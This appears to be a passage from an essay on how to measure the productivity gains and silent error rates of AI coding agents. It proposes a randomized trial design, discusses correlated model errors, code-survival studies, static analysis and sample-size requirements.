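If errors had been independent, the strict scores would have been much lower, at about 70% for Astra (0.978¹⁶) and 23% for Opus 5.5. They were higher because each model tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, so a scientist who has checked an agent's work on one simulation has limited evidence about its work on the next, even if the two look alike.

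These percentages do not apply to coding agents. The models had no tools, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model failed. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try. In 8% of the wrong answers, however, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed what was different, as the frequency explanation predicts.

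### A study that could separate the effects

A better trial would start by listing all the work each participant plans to do in the next month, including tasks they would refuse to do without AI. Before anyone knows which tasks will allow an agent, two specialists would rate each task on how many public examples exist, whether an independent check is available and how complete the specification is. Researchers could then test the frequency, checking and specification explanations separately. Participants would also state the most hours they would spend on each task without an agent, which would identify Cadillac tasks.

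The researchers would then randomly assign tasks within each type to be done with or without AI. Many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, so the trial could require that for only a fifth of tasks. It would need about 56% more tasks to match the precision of an even split, but fewer people might drop out or withhold tasks. Fixed tasks with known answers could supplement the participants' own. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes preparing about 50 tasks every few months and reporting speedups by task type. It estimates that testing each new model would cost about $10,000.

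Participants would separately record the time they spend instructing the agent, writing code, checking results and repairing mistakes. When working without the agent, they would record the same categories except instruction. They would also separately record the time when the agent runs while they do something else.

Finding silent errors requires reviewers who don't know how each program was written. They would run independent checks on all the numerical programs, then return after six and twelve months to record every correction and the hours it took. Studies rarely follow agents' code for that long. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists follow-up periods as short as three days. It also describes a study in which projects removed agents' code at about the same rate as people's code, but made corrective changes to agents' code about 1.5 times as often.

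Counting later bug fixes is not enough to show that AI-written code has more faults, because busy programmers make more changes of every kind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked at what programmers did in the week after merging a pull request. A bug fix followed AI-written pull requests 5.3 percentage points more often than others, but a new feature also followed them 4.8 points more often. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the extra fixes were not good evidence of extra faults. A new trial should also compare the increase in fixes with the increase in new features.

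Researchers could also search the latest version of each program for faults that were present at the start. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does this with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. It identifies each fault by the rule it breaks and the surrounding lines, so a fault can be found again even if the code has moved. Static analysis would miss a term left out of an equation, so the numerical tests would still be necessary.

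The number of tasks needed depends on how rare the errors are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 4%, a trial with two equal groups would need about 65 numerical tasks in each. To detect a difference between 4% and 2%, it would need more than 1,100 in each, which would make it larger than METR's second trial.
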